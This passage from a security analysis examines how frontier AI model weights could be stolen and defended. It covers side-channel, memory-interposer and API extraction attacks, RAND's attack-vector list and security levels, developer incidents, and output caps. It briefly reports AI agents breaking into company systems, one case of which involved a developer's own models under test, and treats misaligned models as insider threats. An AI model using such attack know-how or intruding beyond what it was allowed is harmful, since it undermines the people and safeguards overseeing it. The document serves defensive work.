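Horvath and colleagues also put an antenna 100 centimetres from an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, behind glass, while the card ran a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. For each of three weight matrices, they assumed the attacker already knew seven weights, then tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The signal is evidently real, but they call exploiting it at that distance "not yet practical". Metal shielding would also block it.

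An attacker may not need to steal every weight. Many companies adapt a freely available model by changing a small subset of its weights, so only the changed weights are secret. An attacker would still need every weight of a fully proprietary model.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of a commercial model using only its public interface. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If the list has 1,024 numbers, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways, however large the vocabulary is. An attacker who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list and reconstruct the layer, except for differences that don't affect the output.

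The attack cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It did not recover the models' other layers. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The scores were an intended output, so this was not strictly a side channel. But a diagram would have shown them as an answer to a customer, and few analysts would have realized that they could reveal the last layer.

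### Breaking into protected memory

Some server processors encrypt a customer's memory so that even the cloud company running the machine should not be able to read it. This is called confidential computing. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that a program is running with this protection. A customer can demand this attestation before sending secrets. AI companies are interested in using the technology to protect users' data and model weights.

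In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on it that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The cheapest, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham and uses a board that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The board makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. WireTap, which costs about $1,000 according to The Hacker News (2025), reads the encrypted data as it passes.

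Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the WireTap approach to the newer DDR5 for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment. The attacker needs control of the machine's operating system as well as physical access.

TEE.fail works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. To sign an attestation, an Intel processor generates a one-time secret number and uses a few bits of it at a time to choose which entry to read from a table. The attacker first records what each entry looks like when encrypted, then watches which ones the processor reads. Each match reveals a few bits of the number. Once the attacker knows the whole number, they can use it and the finished signature to calculate the secret signing key. With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestations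 for programs that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check for protected AI processors while running the work unprotected.

Forged attestations matter more for model weights than the slow reading of radio signals does. A key may be only a few hundred bits long, while a trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 trillion bits. If a company's server sends the key for decrypting its weights to any machine with a valid attestation, a thief with a forged attestation could get all the weights at once.

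The chip makers do not plan to fix this in existing products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope, the same answer it gave about Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves unchanged an earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption with a software update.

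AMD bases its answer on a technical paper from 2020, so the published threat model predates the attack, which is unusual. AMD considered physical attacks and placed them outside what the product protects against, rather than wrongly ruling them out as impossible, so preventing them falls to whoever guards the building. That division of labour is reasonable in a well-guarded data centre, where, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out, installing an interposer is harder.

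Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. Chuang and colleagues make a narrower point, that many customers use the technology because they do not want to trust the operator. Customers who rely on the operator's guards are trusting the operator again. KU Leuven also names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways to reach a server. The maker is honest about excluding physical access, but customers who did not read the exclusion will have a threat model that is missing these attacks.

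Some users knew about such attacks and dismissed them as too expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) had already described how an attacker with enough money and knowledge could tap the connection to memory. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 from that paper, at least 170 times what they spent. A team that had rated the attack unlikely because of its cost would have needed to revise its threat model.

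Manufacturers can also fix vulnerabilities outside their stated threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD issued updates for it.

Guards would not help against TDXRay, because the attack needs only software. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) took the role of a malicious cloud company and watched which parts of memory a protected program used, without reading the contents. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or fragment in a table, and the memory locations it reads reveal the words. The reconstructed prompts were on average 91.5 per cent similar to the originals for the language model Llama 3.2 and 94.2 per cent for Gemma 3. The attack recovers prompts but not the model's weights. Protecting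 the graphics processor does not prevent it, because the lookup takes place on the main processor.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the remedy to programmers, who can write software whose memory use does not depend on secrets. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer this way and found the loss of speed acceptable. This defence also works against memory-watching attacks that nobody has published yet.

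### Conversations in encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as they produce it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use these patterns to tell what a conversation was about. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

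Researchers sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained software to tell the two groups apart. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find between 5 and 20 per cent of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering.

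That projection is fragile, as McDonald and Bar Or partly acknowledge. With fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model, they could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught a fifth of the real conversations would be right in only one of six alarms. An alarm would then be poor evidence against any one person, but it would still help the eavesdropper choose whom to watch.

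OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences after the researchers contacted them in June 2025, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece. In a test on one model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, where 100 is perfect. Microsoft (2025) no longer considers the attack a practical risk, but the score is still high and such attacks improve with more data.

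The providers could have acted sooner. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) had already inferred the topic and language of ChatGPT conversations from network traffic, and the internet company Cloudflare had added random padding to its own AI services that year after a related attack. By 2025 this path was publicly listed, but many providers had not defended against it. *NetEcho* (2025) tries to recover whole conversations, not just their topics.

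### Why recorded thefts are so rare

Publicly documented thefts through side channels are very rare. For example, The Hacker News (2025) reports that there is no evidence anyone has used TEE.fail in a real attack. Either intruders seldom use side channels, or they do so without getting caught.

Intruders have easier routes. CISA's red team found readable passwords or unprotected keys at all five organisations it tested, and a stolen password can give an intruder an exact copy of a file within hours. An attacker may not need an interposer even against confidential computing. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors using only software. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, another software attack, lets a malicious cloud company read and change protected memory on AMD machines and succeeds every time.

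The other explanation is also plausible, because an antenna or a tap on a network cable leaves nothing in the victim's logs. KU Leuven warns that someone with access to the server could carry out Battering RAM "without leaving any trace". Suppose investigators would recognise only one side-channel theft in 50. After 50 such thefts, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that they had recognised none ((49/50)⁵⁰). (The detection rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one.)

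The explanation for the lack of recorded side-channel thefts probably depends on what the thief wants. Thieves who want all the weights of a large model probably use easier routes, because reading the weights one by one from a chip's emissions is still impractically slow. The lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence that thieves don't use side channels to get a short key or the topic of a conversation, because those attacks need few resources and the victim may never learn that anything has leaked.

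Some tests could help show whether real attackers use these methods. TDXRay causes unusually many memory interruptions in a protected program, and Hornetz and colleagues suggest that a monitor inside the protected machine could watch for them. If many cloud customers confirmed that such monitors caught staged attacks, then ran them for a year and found nothing, that would suggest real attackers rarely use this method. Operators could also open a random sample of servers to look for interposers, though a thief might have removed the interposer after copying the key. Services that check attestations could look for one processor's key being used in two places at once.

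None of these tests would detect someone listening from outside. If a stolen model surfaced, its weights might help show how it was taken, because weights measured from radio signals would probably contain scattered errors. An exact copy would suggest that the thief took the file itself, although the thief could have decrypted it with a key stolen through a side channel.

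## Threat models for frontier model weights set against the record

AI developers keep their detailed threat models private, so outsiders cannot check whether those threat models include poisoned updates, forgotten keys, bribed contractors or side channels. The nearest public substitute is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists ways to steal a frontier model. RAND meant the list to help developers update their own threat models, and later work has built on it.

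### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a single technique, such as guessing a password, and a real attack path usually strings several together. Four categories cover familiar digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The rest cover attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (including side channels), physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence (bribery, extortion or planting an employee). The most extreme entry is a military takeover of the data centre.

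To compile the list, RAND reviewed the literature and interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It kept a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

This rule keeps out speculation, but it also limits the list to attacks that somebody has already carried out or expects. A list made under the same rule in 2017 would probably have included side channels as a category but not the route that Spectre used.

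RAND calls its list of attack vectors "not exhaustive" and assumes that others exist which security experts do not yet know about, especially among states. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A list based mainly on known cases will therefore understate states' capabilities, as breach statistics do.

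The experts also scored how feasible each vector was for different attackers, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. They largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about state attackers and about physical, human, supply-chain and side-channel attacks. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers and routes that a well-defended company has most reason to worry about.

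### Five levels of attacker and five of security

RAND sorts attackers into five levels by people, time and money.

| Attacker level | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with access | Several months | $1 million |
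| 4. Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a level of attacker. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" attackers at level 3. RAND uses weaker wording for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations at level 5.

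RAND used the feasibility scores to decide which defences each security level needs. If a vector scored above 1 for attackers at level 3 but not for weaker ones, the defence against it first appears in SL3. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker levels of attacker and above 1 for states, and RAND suggests that many companies may not be considering them.

The experts then added measures that do not depend on any one attack vector. The main one is several independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

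### Newer lists and a draft standard

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach from model weights to the secret techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 attack vectors, most of them taken from the earlier RAND list, and describes six as new: poisoning training data so that a model leaks secrets, risks from former employees, drawing information out of people in conversation, surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, and looking over someone's shoulder.

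The revised list has six more entries than the original 38, but some of the original entries were also merged, dropped or split. Password guessing, for example, no longer has its own entry, while seduction and front operations now do. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how much a list covers. Some of the additions matter for model weights. The 2024 list had no entry for former employees, for instance, although a former engineer with a working password could steal a model.

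Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that their catalogue "should not be considered exhaustive". They started from the earlier list, so the large overlap between the two cannot be used to estimate how many vectors are missing. Such a capture-recapture estimate would require lists compiled independently.

The newest work on the highest security level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues for the SL5 Task Force. Contributors to this non-profit project include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims for security that can withstand the most capable states. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

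Under the draft, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves" that run only approved, signed code. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data.

Network isolation is hard to maintain. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on isolated classified networks. An analyst who marked an attack route "impossible" because the network was isolated could easily be wrong.

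Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, and whether encryption can secure a long-distance link against a state. They name misaligned AI models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but in this version they propose no measures specific to it.

### Eight routes checked against the list

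The cases in earlier sections are a rough test of RAND's 2024 list. In the table, "specifically" means that an entry, with its explanation and examples, describes the important step well enough for a defender to know what sort of thing to check. "In general terms" means that only a broader entry covers the step. The table lists the routes in the order the cases became public, because RAND could have learned from the first four.

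| Route and case | Case public | Closest entry in RAND's list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged privileges (MulVAL test) | 2015 | Expanding illegitimate access | In general terms |
| Poisoned update (SolarWinds) | 2020 | Services and equipment the organisation uses | Specifically |
| Placed employee (North Korean IT workers) | 2022 | Candidate placement | Specifically |
| Stolen signing key (Microsoft) | 2023 | Access to secret material undermining a protocol | Specifically |
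| Partner network (CISA's red team) | July 2024 | Vendors with access to information | In general terms |
| Leftover backdoor (CISA's red team) | November 2024 | None | Absent |
| Bribed contractor (Coinbase) | May 2025 | Bribes and cooperation | In general terms |
| Side channel (attacks on protected memory) | Autumn 2025 | Side-channel attacks | Specifically |

RAND's list specifically covers three of the four older cases, but only one of the four newer ones. RAND cites both SolarWinds and the Microsoft theft as examples, so covering those doesn't show foresight. Eight hand-picked cases cannot establish a rate, and another reviewer might classify two or three of them differently. For instance, the rating for placed employees is generous. RAND describes candidate placement as a costly method in which a state trains agents for sensitive jobs, but the North Korean workers used stolen identities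 to get ordinary remote jobs in bulk.

The entry for side channels does show foresight. RAND noted that many experts thought leaking a whole model through a side channel was infeasible, but that an attacker could steal a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to them. It also warned that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet protect against physical attacks. More than a year later, researchers used interposers to steal such keys, although the 2019 paper on tapping memory had already made the general idea public.

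The clearest gap in RAND's list is the backdoor that an earlier intruder leaves on a company's server. RAND lists backdoors, but uses the term for flaws that someone deliberately puts into a product. Mandiant's count of "prior compromise" cases shows that entry through leftover access is not rare. Still, RAND recommends frequent checks for existing intruders from SL3 upwards, so a developer that followed this advice might find such a backdoor.

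Misjudged privileges are harder to cover in a list. RAND's list includes both exploiting known flaws and gaining further rights, but MulVAL's error concerned how much control particular flaws gave an attacker. Correcting that kind of error requires examining or attacking the actual system.

As with ATT&CK, a developer that copies all 38 entries into its threat model still has to work out how each applies to its own systems.

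### Incidents at AI developers

Whole models have already leaked. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites cases involving Meta and Mistral. Meta had sent its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and in March 2023 somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of the company's models. In both cases the developer had given out the copy that leaked. RAND's entry for additional, less secure copies covers such leaks only in general terms, because it mainly describes backups and files that staff have forgotten.

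Other insiders took documents. The US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, he copied material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google said that it had strict safeguards against such theft and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement after investigating. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The files were far smaller than a model's weights, so a limit designed to stop someone copying a whole model would not have stopped him.

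Two incidents became public in October 2026. In the first, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

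In the second case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. RAND's entry on eavesdropping mentions planted microphones, so its list covered the alleged method.

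According to the evaluator METR, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Few lists of insiders had included a developer's own AI models.

None of these 2026 incidents is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights. For the two in October, the evidence comes mainly from the companies themselves, which know their systems best but have a strong interest in reassuring customers. Finding "no sign" of access also doesn't prove there was none, because the records that would show it may be missing, as Microsoft's were.

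The Anthropic intrusion raises a problem for RAND's attacker levels, which measure an attacker by people, time and money. AI agents let a small team do in hours what might once have taken skilled people weeks. Nevo led the 2024 RAND report and now proposes a national effort to reach SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. If he is right, an attacker with a level 2 budget may soon be able to do what RAND's experts expected only from level 3, and the 2024 feasibility scores will be too low.

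### Attackers that developers leave out

Developers' public commitments also leave some attackers out. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a security standard called ASL-3 when it released its then most capable model. The standard covered attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not by sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic said it excluded the state programmes because the model would not add much to the harm they could already do. The company has since revised its policy. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend security at roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities.

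RAND states that SL2 does not cover insiders, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL4 covers most of what leading states routinely do but not their top-priority operations. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 at the earliest. Until a developer reaches SL5, it cannot credibly promise to stop a capable state that makes stealing the weights a top priority.

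Anthropic's exclusion, like AMD's exclusion of physical attacks, leaves the risk to somebody else. Its reason also depends on the model, since a state might gain little from a chatbot but a great deal from a system that automates AI research. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have such a system in mind for SL5.

A developer that has only blocked every vector on RAND's list that level 3 attackers can use would overstate its security by calling its weights "secure against level 3 attackers". An unlisted vector has no feasibility score, so the scoring method assigns no defence to it. RAND's independent layers of defence help, but the number of layers each level needs is also a matter of expert judgement. RAND did not build a system to each specification and have people attack it, and it describes the levels as a rough guide, not a standard.

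A developer could be right that it would "likely thwart" each attacker and still probably lose its weights within a few years. RAND's feasibility scores concern a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. For example, if a hypothetical system stops 95 per cent of the operations against it and faces ten independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

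A developer can justify a narrower claim, such as "an outside team with ten experts, four months and employee credentials failed to copy the weights in March". Readers can judge what the test left out because the claim describes it and gives its date. Even several such failures are limited evidence of security, since an attacker who succeeds one time in three would fail three independent exercises in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

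A list of attack routes can therefore help a developer decide what to fix first, but before calling its weights safe, the developer also needs defences that work against routes missing from the list.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Each extra copy of the weights adds branches to the attack tree, because a thief could steal that copy instead of another. At SL3, RAND recommends storing the weights in a small number of centrally managed places and requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new copy. Removing a copy would block any route that depends on it, whether through a forgotten backup, a bribed administrator or an undiscovered flaw. However, researchers would wait longer for approval, and the company would have fewer other copies to use if a data centre failed.

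Cutting the number of people with access similarly reduces risk without the company having to know which method an attacker would use. Suppose each person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year (an invented figure) of being bribed, threatened or tricked into giving the weights away. With 500 people, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 39 per cent a year, and with 20 it is about 2 per cent.

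RAND suggests at SL3 that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them through a system that limits its output. Its experts disagreed sharply about how few people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

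The objectors have a point, because researchers study models by looking inside them. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers) give full access to the weights and would break its rules. Better interfaces could reduce the conflict, but someone has to build them and check that nobody can misuse them.

The count also has to include programs. A list of staff with access would omit the supplier's monitoring program in the weights-file example, so cutting that list from 500 people to 20 would still leave the supplier's update as a way in.

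### A cap on outgoing data

Frontier models are very large, which gives defenders an unusual advantage. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its connections. Defenders can therefore cap outbound data to limit such theft, even if they don't know how the thief got in.

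Suppose the weights file is one terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could send it out in about 28 hours, which fits within a weekend. At 100 kilobytes a second, the transfer would take about 116 days, giving defenders far more time to spot the traffic.

But a limit of 100 kilobytes a second is still too high for a developer facing a patient state attacker. At that rate, more than three copies of a one-terabyte model could leave in a year, and CISA's red team stayed in a federal agency's network for five months. RAND suggests limiting the total flow at SL4 to about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second.

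A thief may not need the whole file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft (2026)* describes compression as a way to make theft easier and suggests making weights harder to compress as one defence. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part of a model may be a tenth of its stored size or less. A copy a tenth of the size would take less than 12 days instead of 116, but it would still take two years at RAND's SL4 rate.

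The limit on output has to apply to all users combined. One of RAND's options for SL3 gives each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte of output a month and allows at most 50 accounts. A single dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to take out a terabyte of weights. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months for weights a tenth of the size. The 50 quotas combined also greatly exceed RAND's example of an overall limit for the same option, which is 1 per cent of the weights' size a year.

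The main objection to capping outgoing data is that legitimate users need it too. Rinberg and colleagues count about 17 bits for each word fragment a model produces, before compression. If each user receives 50 fragments a second, a cap of 1.6 kilobytes a second would serve about 15 people at once. Their best practical lossless compression method cut chatbot text to about a tenth of that size, which would raise the number to about 150. A larger model would allow a proportionally higher cap, but a popular chatbot would still need a far higher one.

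Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme arrangement in which the strong model never sends out text. A weaker model outside the protected area writes the answer and asks the strong one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this corrected about 8 per cent of the answers that the weak model had got wrong and the strong model could get right. When the weak model answered its own questions, it corrected 6.5 per cent. So far, the method is no substitute for direct access to the strong model. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that a thief could use the same compression to get more information out under a cap on outgoing data.

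RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about caps on outgoing data. Some called them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both sides may be right about different systems. A tight cap suits a model that a company uses only for its own research, where most of the data can stay inside. Thiergart and colleagues design theirs for that case, and say it works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. For a public chatbot, a developer can set a looser cap and add other checks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration (2025)* suggests the server should send a message only in reply to an incoming request. It also reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

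Several routes escape the cap altogether:

- A thief can carry out a disk, or take a copy from a backup or customer outside the capped area.
- An attacker who steals an encrypted copy elsewhere needs only the key from inside, and a key is small enough to pass under any practical cap.
- A radio signal or other side channel, though slow, does not use the capped connection.
- Someone can train an imitation on the model's ordinary answers, which RAND lists as model distillation.
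- Trade secrets like those in the Google case fit into a small file or an employee's memory.

The draft SL5 standard itself creates one of these openings. Because of its cap, developers have to move weights between enclaves on encrypted physical media. An attacker could intercept the disk and steal the key separately. Thiergart and colleagues require physical safeguards for these transfers, and acknowledge that the rule might make training a model across several sites infeasible.

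A hardware cap is still one of the better defences against paths that a threat model omits, because it limits the loss from any intrusion that has to use the network, whether the intrusion starts with a poisoned update, a bribed administrator or an unknown software flaw. But a developer has to check that the cap covers every connection and that an intruder cannot change the device that enforces it.

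### Independent drafts and tests from the inside

These measures make a developer less dependent on its list, but the developer still needs one to decide where to put them. To improve the list, it could have two teams model the same system separately and compare the results, since each will probably find threats that the other misses, as happened in the car-industry study. The teams should have different backgrounds, so that they are less likely to share blind spots. For weights, one team could be network engineers and the other people who know hardware, suppliers, recruitment and espionage, the areas where RAND's experts disagreed most.

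Having a second team draft its own list of attack routes doubles the drafting work and shows more people where the company is weak. RAND wants developers at SL4 to treat details of how they protect their weights as sensitive, and adding a second team works against that. The company can limit the risk by vetting both teams and letting only a few people see the combined list. It should not skip the second draft to preserve secrecy, because an attacker may still find a route the first draft missed.

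Red teams can find routes that both drafts missed. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. SL4 adds two exercises that begin inside the protected area. In one, software keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet. In the other, people start from the server that holds the weights and look for any way to get data out. Neither exercise depends on guessing how an intruder got in, so both can expose a leaking network or a forgotten connection that no one had drawn.

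Such testing is expensive, and RAND expects a developer at SL4 to have a security team of about 100 people. It also leaves gaps, because a company cannot ethically have testers threaten an employee's family, and no commercial team can imitate a state with a billion dollars and decades of preparation. The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral points to another difficulty. Outsiders who ignore a company's rules may test routes that an official team would leave alone, but they may also expose customers' data. Developers could reduce this conflict by letting authorised teams attack business systems and suppliers' software as well as the servers that hold the weights.

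The developer should revise its threat model after an incident, even one that happened elsewhere. The Coinbase bribes, for example, should prompt it to ask which contractors can see anything that leads to the weights. If the team only adds a leaf to the attack tree for the last attack, it may miss the different route the next intruder takes. It can avoid this by asking which assumption failed, such as the Microsoft developers' belief about their code library, and where else it relies on a similar one.

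The developer should also keep every dated version of its threat model. Lawyers may object that a written list of unrepaired routes could end up in court, since the SEC's complaint against SolarWinds quoted the company's internal documents. For model weights the record is worth that risk, because without it a developer whose weights are stolen cannot tell whether it had overlooked the thief's route or had listed it and done nothing.
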